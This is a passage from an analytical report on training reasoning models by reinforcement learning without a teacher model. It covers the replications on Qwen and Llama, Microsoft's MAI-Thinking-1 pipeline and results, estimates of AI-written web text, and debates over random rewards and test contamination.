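where R is the final reward and V(s_t) is the value model's prediction from the problem and everything written before that token. GRPO compares the reward with the average of the group instead, which saves the cost of a second model. In PPO, a setting called λ determines how much the calculation also relies on the value model's predictions later in the attempt. At λ = 1 those predictions cancel out, which leaves the formula above. DeepSeek had found PPO much worse than GRPO at the usual value of 0.95 but nearly as good at 1, and Hu and colleagues independently settled on 1. The choice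 of algorithm therefore seems to matter less than getting its settings right.

*DAPO*, from ByteDance and Tsinghua, kept GRPO. Apart from discarding uniform groups, it gained most from changing how training treated attempts that hit the length limit. Plain GRPO penalized these as failures, even when the reasoning was sound but unfinished. Ignoring them raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 36%, and a later penalty that grew gradually as an attempt neared the limit added another 3 points.

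| Run on Qwen2.5-32B | Problems | Updates | Attempts per update | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | mathematics, code and science | over 10,000 | 512 | 47.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | 129,000, mostly mathematics | 1,200 | 8,192 | 48.1% |
| *DAPO* | 17,000, mathematics | about 5,000 | 512 | 50% |

Hu and colleagues used about 9.8 million attempts in training, nearly twice DeepSeek's roughly 5 million. They advertise needing only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but each of their steps used 16 times as many attempts. ByteDance's saving is more convincing, at about 2.6 million attempts, although this leaves out the ones it generated and threw away. The scores are too close to rank, since the range from 47% to 50% amounts to less than one problem.

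The amount of data mattered more than these refinements. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, trained the same base model on only about 8,000 school and competition problems and reached 27.2%. Hu and colleagues also found that progress levelled off quickly with only the 7,500 MATH training problems but continued with larger, more varied sets.

None of these runs used another model's reasoning traces, but some teams used language models to prepare the data. ByteDance used one to rewrite questions, and Hu and colleagues used one to estimate how hard each problem was, tasks that don't require a frontier model.

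In June 2025, the French company Mistral applied the method to a larger commercial model, Mistral Medium 3, which already followed instructions. It used reinforcement learning without traces from other reasoning models. The resulting model, Magistral Medium, solved about 74% of the 2024 AIME, up from 27%. This is close to R1-Zero's score, but outsiders can't repeat the run because the weights are private. In November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released RL-Zero versions of its Olmo 3 along with the pretraining data, which researchers can search for leaked test problems. However, Olmo 3's mid-training mixture included other developers' reasoning traces, so these runs were not teacher-free.

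More recently, *MM-Zero* (2026) and *Spatial-Zero* (2026) extended the approach beyond text. Both use GRPO to train models that interpret images, starting without any collected training examples.

### Replications that copied traces

Other well-known "replications" of reasoning models relied on distillation instead. For s1, researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. The OpenThoughts project assembled a much larger set of traces, at first from R1. DeepSeek itself fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, without any reinforcement learning.

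DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B solved 72.6% of the 2024 AIME, far more than any of the reinforcement learning runs on that base. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained by reinforcement learning alone need enormous computing power and may still fall short of distilled ones. Mistral disagreed in part, since its 24-billion-parameter model did about as well with reinforcement learning alone as with traces from Magistral Medium. Either way, success from training on traces can show only that reasoning passes easily from one model to another, not that a lab could have produced the reasoning itself.

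The examples also have to be the right kind. Before R1, developers commonly fine-tuned base models on short, conventional solutions. When Zeng and colleagues did this before reinforcement learning, the model improved quickly at first but ended up worse than one that had skipped the step, because it explored less. DeepSeek similarly argued that solutions written by people often leave out the checking and second thoughts that a model needs to learn.

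### Why Qwen improved more easily than Llama

Nearly all the early replications used Qwen models, which raised the suspicion that the method depended on something peculiar to them. Zeng and colleagues tested this by training ten base models from several families with the same simple recipe and settings, matching problem difficulty to each model's ability. The table gives scores before and after training for seven of the ten. GSM8K consists of primary-school word problems, and the last column averages six mathematics benchmarks.

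| Base model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21% → 75% | 0.0% → 0.2% | 5% → 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% → 79% | 0.2% → 0.2% | 11% → 22% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 28% → 79% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 11% → 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% → 92% | 0.3% → 15.6% | 40% → 55% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 66% → 90% | 8.6% → 24.0% | 37% → 60% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 79% → 92% | 0.5% → 13.1% | 28% → 50% |
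| Qwen2.5-32B | 93% → 96% | 4.5% → 27.2% | 46% → 62% |

Every model improved, so the method does not depend on Qwen. The average gains were not far apart, at 11 points for Llama and 15 for Qwen2.5-7B, but the two models differed sharply on hard problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both solved almost no AIME problems before training. Qwen then rose to 15.6%, while Llama stayed at 0.2%, or about 2 correct answers in 960 attempts. Llama spent its training learning to do school mathematics reliably, which Qwen could do from the start.

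This may explain why DeepSeek reported that its first attempts at R1-Zero-style training, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, consistently failed. DeepSeek judged those attempts by the AIME and advised others to use larger models. The weaker small models in the table would have failed that test too, even as they improved a great deal on easier problems. Size does matter, since the Open-Reasoner-Zero recipe took Qwen2.5 to 1.0% on the AIME at 0.5 billion parameters, 17.9% at 7 billion and 48.1% at 32 billion. But at a given size, what the base model has already learned matters too.

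Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for what a model needs to improve through reinforcement learning. They trained two models of the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game takes persistence but very little mathematical knowledge. Both models began with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of identical training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

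The difference lay in four habits: checking intermediate results, abandoning a failing approach, breaking a problem into smaller goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen's answers contained all four before reinforcement learning, while Llama's rarely did. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if the habit appears in successful attempts, so it had little to strengthen in Llama.

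To test this explanation, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed the habits, then applied the same reinforcement learning. Llama now matched Qwen. When the solutions contained only empty filler of the same length, Llama stayed at around 30–35%, which rules out longer answers as the cause. When every solution had the right habits but a wrong answer, Llama did as well as with correct solutions, so it was evidently learning how to work through a problem rather than facts or results.

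Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those solutions, so this version of the remedy still relied on a teacher. Gandhi and colleagues then tried continuing Llama's pretraining instead, on mathematical web pages chosen to be rich in the same habits, and Llama again caught up with Qwen. Another company's model sorted the pages, but people can write and select such text themselves. A lab may also be able to use its own model. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), a model corrects its own wrong answers and is then fine-tuned on about 6,000 successful corrections, which teaches it to revise its work.

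Habits are only part of the explanation. In the experiments of Zeng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B learned to check its work three to four times as often but made no progress on the AIME, presumably because it also lacked the mathematical knowledge. Mistral-Small-24B, which started with more of that knowledge, went from almost never checking or backtracking to doing so in about half its answers, and improved greatly. The larger Qwen models hardly changed their habits because they already checked and backtracked, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the large amount of synthetic text in Qwen's pretraining data. Longer answers are also not always a sign of better reasoning. Mistral-7B's answers grew longer because they filled up with gibberish in several languages.

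To check whether Qwen had picked up its habits from the published traces of earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before o1. After about 10,000 updates, it solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. So at least one Qwen model could learn to reason without having seen any reasoning model's traces, though it could still have absorbed text from ordinary chatbots.

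The value of a teacher seems to depend on the model family. With R1's traces, DeepSeek's distilled Llama-3.1-8B solved 50.4% of the 2024 AIME and its distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 55.5%. With the simple reinforcement learning of Zeng and colleagues, the same two base models reached 0.2% and 24.0%. The distilled models had far more training data, so these scores are not a fair comparison of the two methods. But the gap between the families was only 5.1 points when a teacher supplied the reasoning, compared with 23.8 points under reinforcement learning. A lab with a weak base model therefore has the most to lose from distillation controls. Even that lab may need only a modest teacher to get started, which it can download freely, because solutions with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones in Countdown.

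*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training is most likely to stall, with every attempt failing, in fields or styles of reasoning that are new to the model. A Qwen model that learns competition mathematics easily may therefore resemble Llama when trained on an unfamiliar kind of work.

### What small models and competition mathematics cannot show

The replications leave little doubt that the recipe works and is public knowledge. Separate teams matched DeepSeek's result on the same base model using different algorithms and problems, and Zeng and colleagues improved every base model they tried. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as settled that rewarding final answers is enough to teach sophisticated reasoning where answers can be checked, as in mathematics and code.

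It is less clear how much the scores reflect new ability. The 2024 AIME took place before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so the model's pretraining data may have included the problems and solutions. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that overlapped with its tests, but admits it could not catch paraphrases. On the 2025 AIME, whose newer problems are a better guide, the 32-billion-parameter model of Hu and colleagues scored 36.0%, down from 48.1% on the 2024 one, and R1 scored 75%, down from 79.8%. The two competitions may differ in difficulty, but the drops are too small for memorized answers to explain most of the performance.

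Mathematics is also unusually convenient because answers can be easy to check. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which a program can check instantly and almost without error. Training on such problems carries over to some other tests. Hu and colleagues' model scored 74.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult multiple-choice questions, compared with 69.2% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. But such training helped R1-Zero little in software engineering. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because running the tests takes so long, and it expected more training to help. *SARL* (2026) describes the reliance on checkable answers as a bottleneck for subjects where the truth is ambiguous.

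The replicators also skipped the most expensive step, pretraining, by downloading base models that Alibaba, Meta and Mistral had paid to train. Their experiments show that a capable base model can learn to reason without a teacher, but not what it takes to build a base that good, or whether the method keeps working up to the frontier. MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft AI trained from its own base model, is a closer test of both.

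## How far has a well-funded lab got without another lab's model?

Microsoft had less need than most companies to build a reasoning model without a teacher. According to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, it was once OpenAI's exclusive partner and is still a major reseller of other companies' models. Yet in June 2026 its AI division released MAI-Thinking-1 and said it had not distilled any other developer's model. Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, documents the project from the web crawl to the final tests. Microsoft pretrained its own base model at a scale that allows comparison with commercial rivals.

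### The base model

MAI-Thinking-1 is a mixture-of-experts model. In half of its 78 layers, a router sends each token to 8 of 512 small networks, called experts, so each token uses only 35 billion of the model's roughly 1 trillion parameters. Microsoft pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens with 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Code made up 55% of the training data, science and engineering 16%, and mathematics 5%. Good mathematical text was scarce, so the model trained on it about five times. Microsoft added no text written by language models and tried to filter such text out of its web crawl.

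Mid-training used another 3.55 trillion tokens and raised the share of science and mathematics to 35%. Microsoft drew only on its existing pretraining corpus, whereas Olmo 3's developers mixed in other labs' reasoning traces at this stage.

Microsoft tried to keep machine-written text out of pretraining, and its base model still came close to the best open Chinese ones. Microsoft compared the models by the average number of bits each needs to encode a byte of text it has not seen, where a lower figure means better prediction. On worked solutions to advanced mathematics problems, Microsoft's model needed 0.384 bits, Moonshot's Kimi K2 0.385 and DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro 0.379. The order was the same on science and on code. Microsoft had used the same tests to choose its data mixture, which gives its model some advantage.

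### Learning to reason without examples

Microsoft began reinforcement learning directly from the mid-trained model, with an opening prompt borrowed from DeepSeek's R1-Zero. It first limited attempts to 8,000 tokens, because long attempts by a weak model mostly waste computing, then doubled the limit repeatedly until it reached 128,000.

A run of thousands of steps can fail because the model becomes so sure of its habits that its attempts all look alike, or so unsure that its choice of words becomes erratic. Entropy measures this. Microsoft estimated it as the average of −log π over the tokens the model writes, where π is the probability the model gave to each token. Its main change to GRPO steers entropy towards a target by moving the upper clipping limit. The limits on the probability ratio ρ are

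1 − ε and 1/(1 − ε) + k

With Microsoft's setting of ε = 0.6, the lower limit is 0.4 and the upper limit is 2.5 + k. After each step, the procedure raises k by 0.25 if entropy is below 0.3 and lowers it by the same amount if entropy is above 0.3. It keeps k between 0 and 2.5, so the upper limit stays between 2.5 and 5. Raising the upper limit restores variety, which is why ByteDance had raised its own to a fixed 1.28. Microsoft found that adjusting the limit during the run worked better than adding an entropy bonus to the objective. Its other change to GRPO was the hard cap of 50 on ρ.

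Sampling caused a subtler problem. When the model wrote its attempts, it chose only among the most likely tokens, which together held 97% of the probability. If the update then included the other tokens, the model being trained no longer matched the one that had written the text, and training collapsed within a few steps. Microsoft therefore recorded which tokens it had excluded and excluded them again during the update.

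The reward also had two corrections. One was a bonus for reasoning in English, because non-English words tended to appear when training was becoming unstable. The bonus shrank with each non-English word and disappeared at 200. The other correction penalised long attempts, more heavily on easier problems. An attempt of the maximum length lost 0.2 points on a problem the model solved 80% of the time, but only 0.025 on one it solved 10% of the time. Microsoft dropped this penalty when it extended the limit to 128,000 tokens.

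Only the first run started without any reasoning traces. Microsoft started later runs from checkpoints fine-tuned on traces from its own earlier models, so the released model did imitate its predecessors' reasoning.

Microsoft published excerpts that show how the reasoning changed. One problem from the 2024 AIME is to find the sum of the three values of k for which (x − 18)(x − 72)(x − 98)(x − k)/x reaches its minimum at exactly two positive values of x. An early checkpoint guessed the minimum points from the numbers in the formula and answered 704. A later one derived four candidates, 8, 32, 200 and 512. It rejected 512, because one of the two minimum points would then be negative, and correctly answered 240. In software tasks, later checkpoints ran the project's tests, while early ones only looked over their changes. Microsoft chose these examples, so they don't measure how much the reasoning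 changed overall.

### Three specialists, then one model

Microsoft trained three specialist models in parallel. The first learned mathematics, science and competitive programming. Its problems came from textbooks, academic papers, forums, competition archives and outside suppliers. A third of the science and mathematics questions were originally proofs, which are hard to check, so a language model rewrote them as questions with a definite answer. Microsoft ran each conversion three times and discarded the problem if the versions disagreed.

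The second specialist learned agentic coding and the use of software tools. For its coding tasks, Microsoft began with 102 million pull requests (proposed code changes) from GitHub and kept 4.87 million accepted ones that included tests and addressed a recorded issue. A language-model agent tried to get each project running and succeeded with 2.08 million. Microsoft then kept only the tasks whose tests failed without the original fix and passed with it, which left 265,617. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* lists more than 8 million training environments, which presumably counts single questions as well. Mixing science and mathematics problems into this run made it more stable and improved the model's coding and tool use, but the agentic tasks did not improve its science and mathematics.

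The third specialist learned helpfulness and safety, largely from human preferences and language-model judges.

To merge the three specialists, Microsoft fine-tuned a single model on their traces. Science, mathematics and competitive programming supplied 56% of the examples but 89% of the tokens, because their traces are long. A short final round of reinforcement learning improved safety and style. Microsoft had to keep some science and coding problems in that round because the model's reasoning otherwise slowly got worse. According to Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, the design is closer to DeepSeek's R1 than to its V4, because Microsoft merged the specialists by supervised fine-tuning on finished traces rather than by on-policy distillation. The overall plan was therefore already established, and Microsoft mostly added the engineering that kept it running.

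### Results

The table compares MAI-Thinking-1 with models from Anthropic (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of tasks done from a command line. A dash means the developer reported no score.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek V4 | Kimi K2.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
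|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 93.1% | – | – | 95.6% | 99.8% | – |
| AIME 2026 | 94.5% | – | – | 96.4% | – | – | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.2% | 82.4% | 90.1% | 90.5% | 89.9% | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.7% | 83.3% | 93.5% | 89.6% | – | – | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.5% | 73.1% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 79.6% | 80.8% | – |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 52.8% | – | 55.4% | 58.6% | – | 53.4% | 57.7% |
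| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.0% | 46.4% | 67.9% | 66.7% | 59.1% | 65.4% | 75.1% |

*Introducing MAI Thinking 1* accurately describes Microsoft AI's model as "toe-to-toe" with Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, but this is the model's most favourable software comparison. It trailed Opus by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 19 on Terminal-Bench, even though Microsoft ignored Terminal-Bench's time limits. Microsoft attributed the Terminal-Bench gap to not having trained the model in this kind of command-line environment. Microsoft AI conceded in its technical report that the model "does not lead the field".

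The mathematics scores probably don't depend much on memorized answers. The 2026 AIME took place in February, after Microsoft's web training data ends in September 2025, yet the model scored only 2.5 points lower than on the 2025 contest. The LiveCodeBench v6 score is less reassuring because its problems date from between May 2023 and April 2025, so Microsoft had to rely on its filters to keep them out of training.

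Microsoft also paid professional raters to compare answers to 1,276 requests in English. The raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet 4.6 in 49% of cases and Sonnet in 45%, with the rest tied. On a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, MAI-Thinking-1's average lead over Sonnet was 0.07 ± 0.06. Another Microsoft page calls this result parity, which is fairer than calling it a victory. Against Opus 4.6, MAI-Thinking-1 won 43% of comparisons and lost 52%. The raters liked the model's brevity and style, but found no clear difference in accuracy or in how well it followed instructions. The test suited the model because some of the requests came from logs of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and Microsoft had trained the model's style partly on Copilot logs. The test also left out tasks that need coding environments or outside tools, on which the model does worst in benchmarks.

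### How far behind was it?

The closest match to MAI-Thinking-1 in the table is DeepSeek V3.2, released in December 2025. The two are within two points of each other on GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and Microsoft's model is about four points ahead on the other two tests they share. That puts MAI-Thinking-1 roughly six months behind DeepSeek. It was further behind the American leaders. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and GPT-5.4, released in March, both beat it on every test for which they have a score. DeepSeek was itself some months behind the leaders when it released V3.2, so a total lag of between six months and a year seems a fair estimate. The lag was shortest in contest mathematics and longest in agentic work.

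This figure is rough because Microsoft took the other models' scores from their developers, who test in different ways. The table also predates the strongest public models in December 2026, which are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

The lag can't be attributed to the lack of a teacher. MAI-Thinking-1 was the first reasoning model that the Microsoft AI team built itself, and it uses fewer parameters per token than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it would probably have trailed even with a teacher. Still, a teacher may help most with agentic work. US agencies say that Moonshot distilled Claude, and Anthropic says that Moonshot targeted skills including tool use and coding. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 beat MAI-Thinking-1 by 21 points on Terminal-Bench but by only 2 on the 2026 AIME. However, MAI-Thinking-1's lack of command-line training could also explain much of the Terminal-Bench gap.

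### How independent was it?

Microsoft's claim is narrower than it may sound. Bouchard (2026), in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?*, pointed out that the company excluded synthetic data only from pretraining. Later stages used synthetic tasks and traces from Microsoft's own models. Other developers' models also did some of the work around the training:

| Job | Model that did it |
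|---|---|
| Writing reasoning traces to imitate | Microsoft's own checkpoints |
| Representing web pages for sorting and quality scoring | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, from Alibaba |
| Judging the quality of web pages about programming | Qwen3-30B, from Alibaba |
| Extracting, rewriting and test-solving problems | not named |
| Building software environments and inventing tasks | not named |
| Scoring answers during reinforcement learning | a reward model built on Microsoft's base, plus judges not named |
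| Marking answers in the published tests | GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others |

Microsoft used two of Alibaba's Qwen models to help choose the human-written text for pretraining, but neither model generated any of that text. The smaller model turned every web page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and Microsoft trained its own quality filter on those numbers. The filter discarded the lowest-rated 70% of general English pages. The larger Qwen model rated pages about programming, using a prompt that Microsoft had tuned on about 2,000 human judgements.

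The unnamed models matter more. In one pipeline, models of four strengths attempted every problem. When the strongest rarely reached the reference answer, a judge compared that answer with the model's most common one, and Microsoft dropped the problem if the judge preferred the model's. The agent that got 2 million software projects running must also have been quite capable. Microsoft AI does not say which models it used. Checkpoints from the same project, other Microsoft models or the outside models that the company resells could have done some of this work.

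Using an outside model as a judge would have transferred little ability in mathematics and programming, because the judge only compared answers with a reference, and test programs checked the code. Outside help with building tasks would have been more useful, since Barber and Denain's interviewees saw the supply of good tasks as the main bottleneck. An outside judge could have influenced the helpfulness run most, because judges there scored style, safety and other qualities that have no reference answer.

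MAI-Thinking-1 falls just short of being teacher-free because it used ratings from Qwen models, which another developer built. This hardly matters for distillation controls, since anyone can download those models. Microsoft's detailed and consistent account is that no outside model supplied reasoning traces to copy. It remains unclear whether an outside model helped write the problems, which Microsoft could settle by naming the models it used.

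### Was "learned, not inherited" an advantage?

Microsoft argues against using a teacher model on the grounds that imitated ability, though quicker to acquire, lacks the steerability and robustness needed for long reinforcement learning runs. Huang (2026), in *Microsoft's Approach to LLM*, called this "plausible and unproven" and noted that the company asserts the benefit more than it measures it. Microsoft does not report the natural test, which would start two reinforcement learning runs from the same base model, one of them after supervised fine-tuning on another lab's traces, and see which improved more.

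Microsoft's other findings partly undercut the argument. It warned that fine-tuning a fresh checkpoint on far more than a million traces adds little and risks making the model's outputs too uniform, which leaves little room for exploration. This fits the idea that heavy imitation can hold back later learning, but the traces were Microsoft's own, so the risk comes from the amount of copying, whoever wrote the originals. In smaller amounts, the same method worked well enough for Microsoft to rely on it throughout, and the runs kept improving afterwards. Another lab's traces might still be worse for reasons nobody has tested here.

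The test results don't show an advantage in steerability either. MAI-Thinking-1 beat Sonnet 4.6 by 69 to 50 on IFBench, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions. But it scored slightly lower on two tests of longer and more complex instructions, and the human raters saw no difference. Sonnet is also not known to be a distilled model, so beating it would be little evidence about distillation.

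The drawbacks of training without a teacher are easier to see than the benefits. Bouchard identifies them as the extra machinery needed to keep runs stable, the heavy weighting of mid-training towards science and code, and sudden jumps in training loss during pretraining. The stability work is the best-supported example, because Microsoft AI itself links that problem to starting without reasoning traces. The jumps in loss are not an example, because Microsoft traced them to uneven use of the model's experts, mostly on code, which is unrelated to the lack of a teacher.

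### What could a rival copy?

A lab cut off from frontier models could copy most of the method. Microsoft published its changes to GRPO with their settings, the order in which it lengthened attempts, and the steps for turning textbooks and code repositories into problems. These require a closed model only if the unnamed helper models were closed. Even then, a rival could use its own models or open ones, though it would probably have more errors to filter out.

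Licensed text also seems to have given Microsoft less of an advantage than the company's emphasis on it suggests. Books and journals made up only about 3% of the pretraining mixture, although some of them may be counted under science or mathematics. Most of the rest came from public code and the web. A rival would find it harder to replace the problems, human ratings and test sets that Microsoft bought from specialist suppliers.

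Microsoft's computing power is the hardest part to match. Its largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 GB300 chips, and even choosing the pretraining data required runs that few labs could afford. In an earlier generation of models, Microsoft compared a data mixture weighted towards science with one weighted towards code. The science mixture gave better results on science text in small models. Microsoft then trained two models with 23 billion active parameters, one on each mixture, for about 20 trillion tokens each. The code mixture overtook the science mixture partway through, so a lab that could afford only the small experiments would have chosen the wrong one. Microsoft suspected that two sources of good but repetitive science text had helped small models more than large ones.

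Staff and software matter too. Microsoft went through five generations of base model design and wrote its own reinforcement learning system because no open one met its needs at this scale. The leading Chinese developers already have comparable teams. By Microsoft's own measurements, DeepSeek also has a better base model, though text from other labs may have helped it. MAI-Thinking-1 is evidence that such a lab could keep training competitive reasoning models after losing access to a teacher. A newcomer with a few hundred chips would find the published methods useful but could not repeat the project.

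## Do these models still learn from frontier outputs found on the web?

A lab that never queries a frontier model can still train on what frontier models have written, because other people publish it. Users post chatbot conversations and paste chatbot answers into forums. Programmers upload code that an assistant wrote. Researchers gather model outputs into training sets and release them on sites such as Hugging Face. Web crawlers copy this material along with everything else, usually without a label showing which model wrote it.

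### How much of the web is machine-written?

The best estimates of how much web text is AI-generated use Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month and supplies much of the text for pretraining. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of pages in the August 2026 snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited (95% interval: 22.9% to 24.4%). The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

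The team ran one detector on 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots and a second detector on the English ones. Detectors err in both directions, so the raw count needs correcting. Suppose a detector catches a fraction s of machine-written pages and wrongly flags a fraction α of human ones. If the true share of machine-written pages is p, it flags a share

f = sp + α(1 − p), which gives p = (f − α)/(s − α)

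Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version, in which the error rates vary with language, page length and type of site. They measured α on snapshots from before 2022, when language models had written almost nothing on the web, and s on texts of known authorship.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8% for English-only pages, using the same detector, Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for pages the detector missed, but this explains only part of the gap. Even if the detector caught just half of the machine-written pages, with 1% false alarms, the true share would be 18%. The teams' cut-offs probably explain more. Pew Research Center, which ran Bestvater and colleagues' smaller study, reports that the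 detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. In Visokay and colleagues' larger study, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, which suggests a looser cut-off. Together, the two studies support only a broad range for English pages, from a tenth to a third.

We also can't infer much about reasoning from the share of pages that are machine-written. Visokay and colleagues found the most machine-written text on the least connected sites, such as those of small local businesses, and much less on university sites (6.1%) than on .com sites (29.5%). Labs discard many low-quality pages and favor educational ones, so their training data probably contains a smaller share of machine-written text than the web as a whole. Neither study counted worked solutions or reasoning traces, which are far more relevant to learning to reason than marketing copy is.

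### What DeepSeek and Alibaba have disclosed

When DeepSeek submitted its R1 paper to Nature, the referees asked about its training data. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers replied that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had taken in whatever AI-generated text was already on the web. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* says that DeepSeek trained this base model, V3-Base, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but noticed that some pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". It says the model may have acquired knowledge from other models this way, but that DeepSeek did not deliberately add OpenAI's outputs during the cooldown, the last part of pretraining.

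DeepSeek has not said how many such answers there were, and outsiders cannot count them. Stanford CRFM, a research center that grades AI developers on disclosure, gave the company no credit in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* for explaining how it acquired its data or which public datasets it used.

The timing limits what V3-Base could have inherited. DeepSeek released it in December 2024, three months after OpenAI released o1, and OpenAI hid o1's working from users. The machine-written answers in V3-Base's corpus must therefore have come mostly from ordinary chatbots, which wrote short solutions with little checking or backtracking. Such solutions could still have helped, because reinforcement learning needs a model that is sometimes right. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati described its effect as moving a correct answer from among the model's top 15 guesses to first place. Science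 News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* added that V3-Base may have guessed well partly because of scraped model outputs.

Less is known about Qwen, the model family used in most of the replications. Alibaba has not released its pretraining corpus. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes how step-by-step solutions were synthesized for post-training and how test problems were removed from the training data, but experiments by outsiders suggest that some test problems remained.

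### Random rewards and leaked answers

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which carry no information about which attempts are right. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points under correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse. Most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

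One explanation is that the test problems were already in Qwen's training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. The table shows the share of problems each model completed word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
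| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, between the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, which it could hardly have done without having seen them. It could also complete 6 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, so replication scores on that contest are somewhat suspect.

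Wu and colleagues then generated long arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and inverted rewards made performance worse. The team concluded that leaked problems explain the success of random rewards on Qwen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that such training shifts the model towards retrieving stored answers. But long arithmetic is a different skill from competition mathematics, so the experiment does not rule out that random rewards bring out some real ability in Qwen.

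Other explanations for the gains don't involve a leak. Clipping restrains unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so even random updates can push a model further towards what it already tends to do. Shao and colleagues thought that this amplified Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) compares the effect to training a model to be more confident. Some of the apparent gain also came from formatting. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on questions in the official chat template, and that much of the later improvement only recovered this loss. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because another team found gains on models outside the Qwen family.

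Whatever the mechanism, the effect depends on what the model learned earlier. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment on two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one after another 5 billion tokens of mid-training, a tiny amount next to the trillions in pretraining. Both learned from the same stored attempts with the same random rewards, yet the outcomes differed. A lab's choice of mid-training data can therefore change how much reinforcement learning seems to achieve.

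None of this shows that Qwen learned from a frontier model, because people wrote the MATH problems and their solutions, and Wu and colleagues point out that GitHub repositories store both. Leaked answers raise scores only on the tests they come from. A style of reasoning absorbed from machine-written solutions would also help with new problems, so testing on new problems cannot detect it. To measure its effect, researchers have to change the pretraining data.

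### What happens when pretraining includes reasoning data?

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) did this with 8-billion-parameter models, each pretrained from scratch on 1 trillion tokens. They pretrained one model only on a general corpus of web text, mathematics and code. For three others, they replaced a fifth of that corpus with reasoning data, mostly questions with worked answers. They then trained the models further with SFT and reinforcement learning.

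The models that saw reasoning data early were better immediately after pretraining, and their lead widened at each later stage, reaching 19% on the hardest tests. The model without early reasoning data did not catch up when given more SFT. Immediately after pretraining, variety in the data mattered more than quality. A broad collection of 336 billion tokens, of mixed quality, raised the mathematics score by 28.4%, while 1.2 million carefully chosen traces from strong teachers raised it only modestly.

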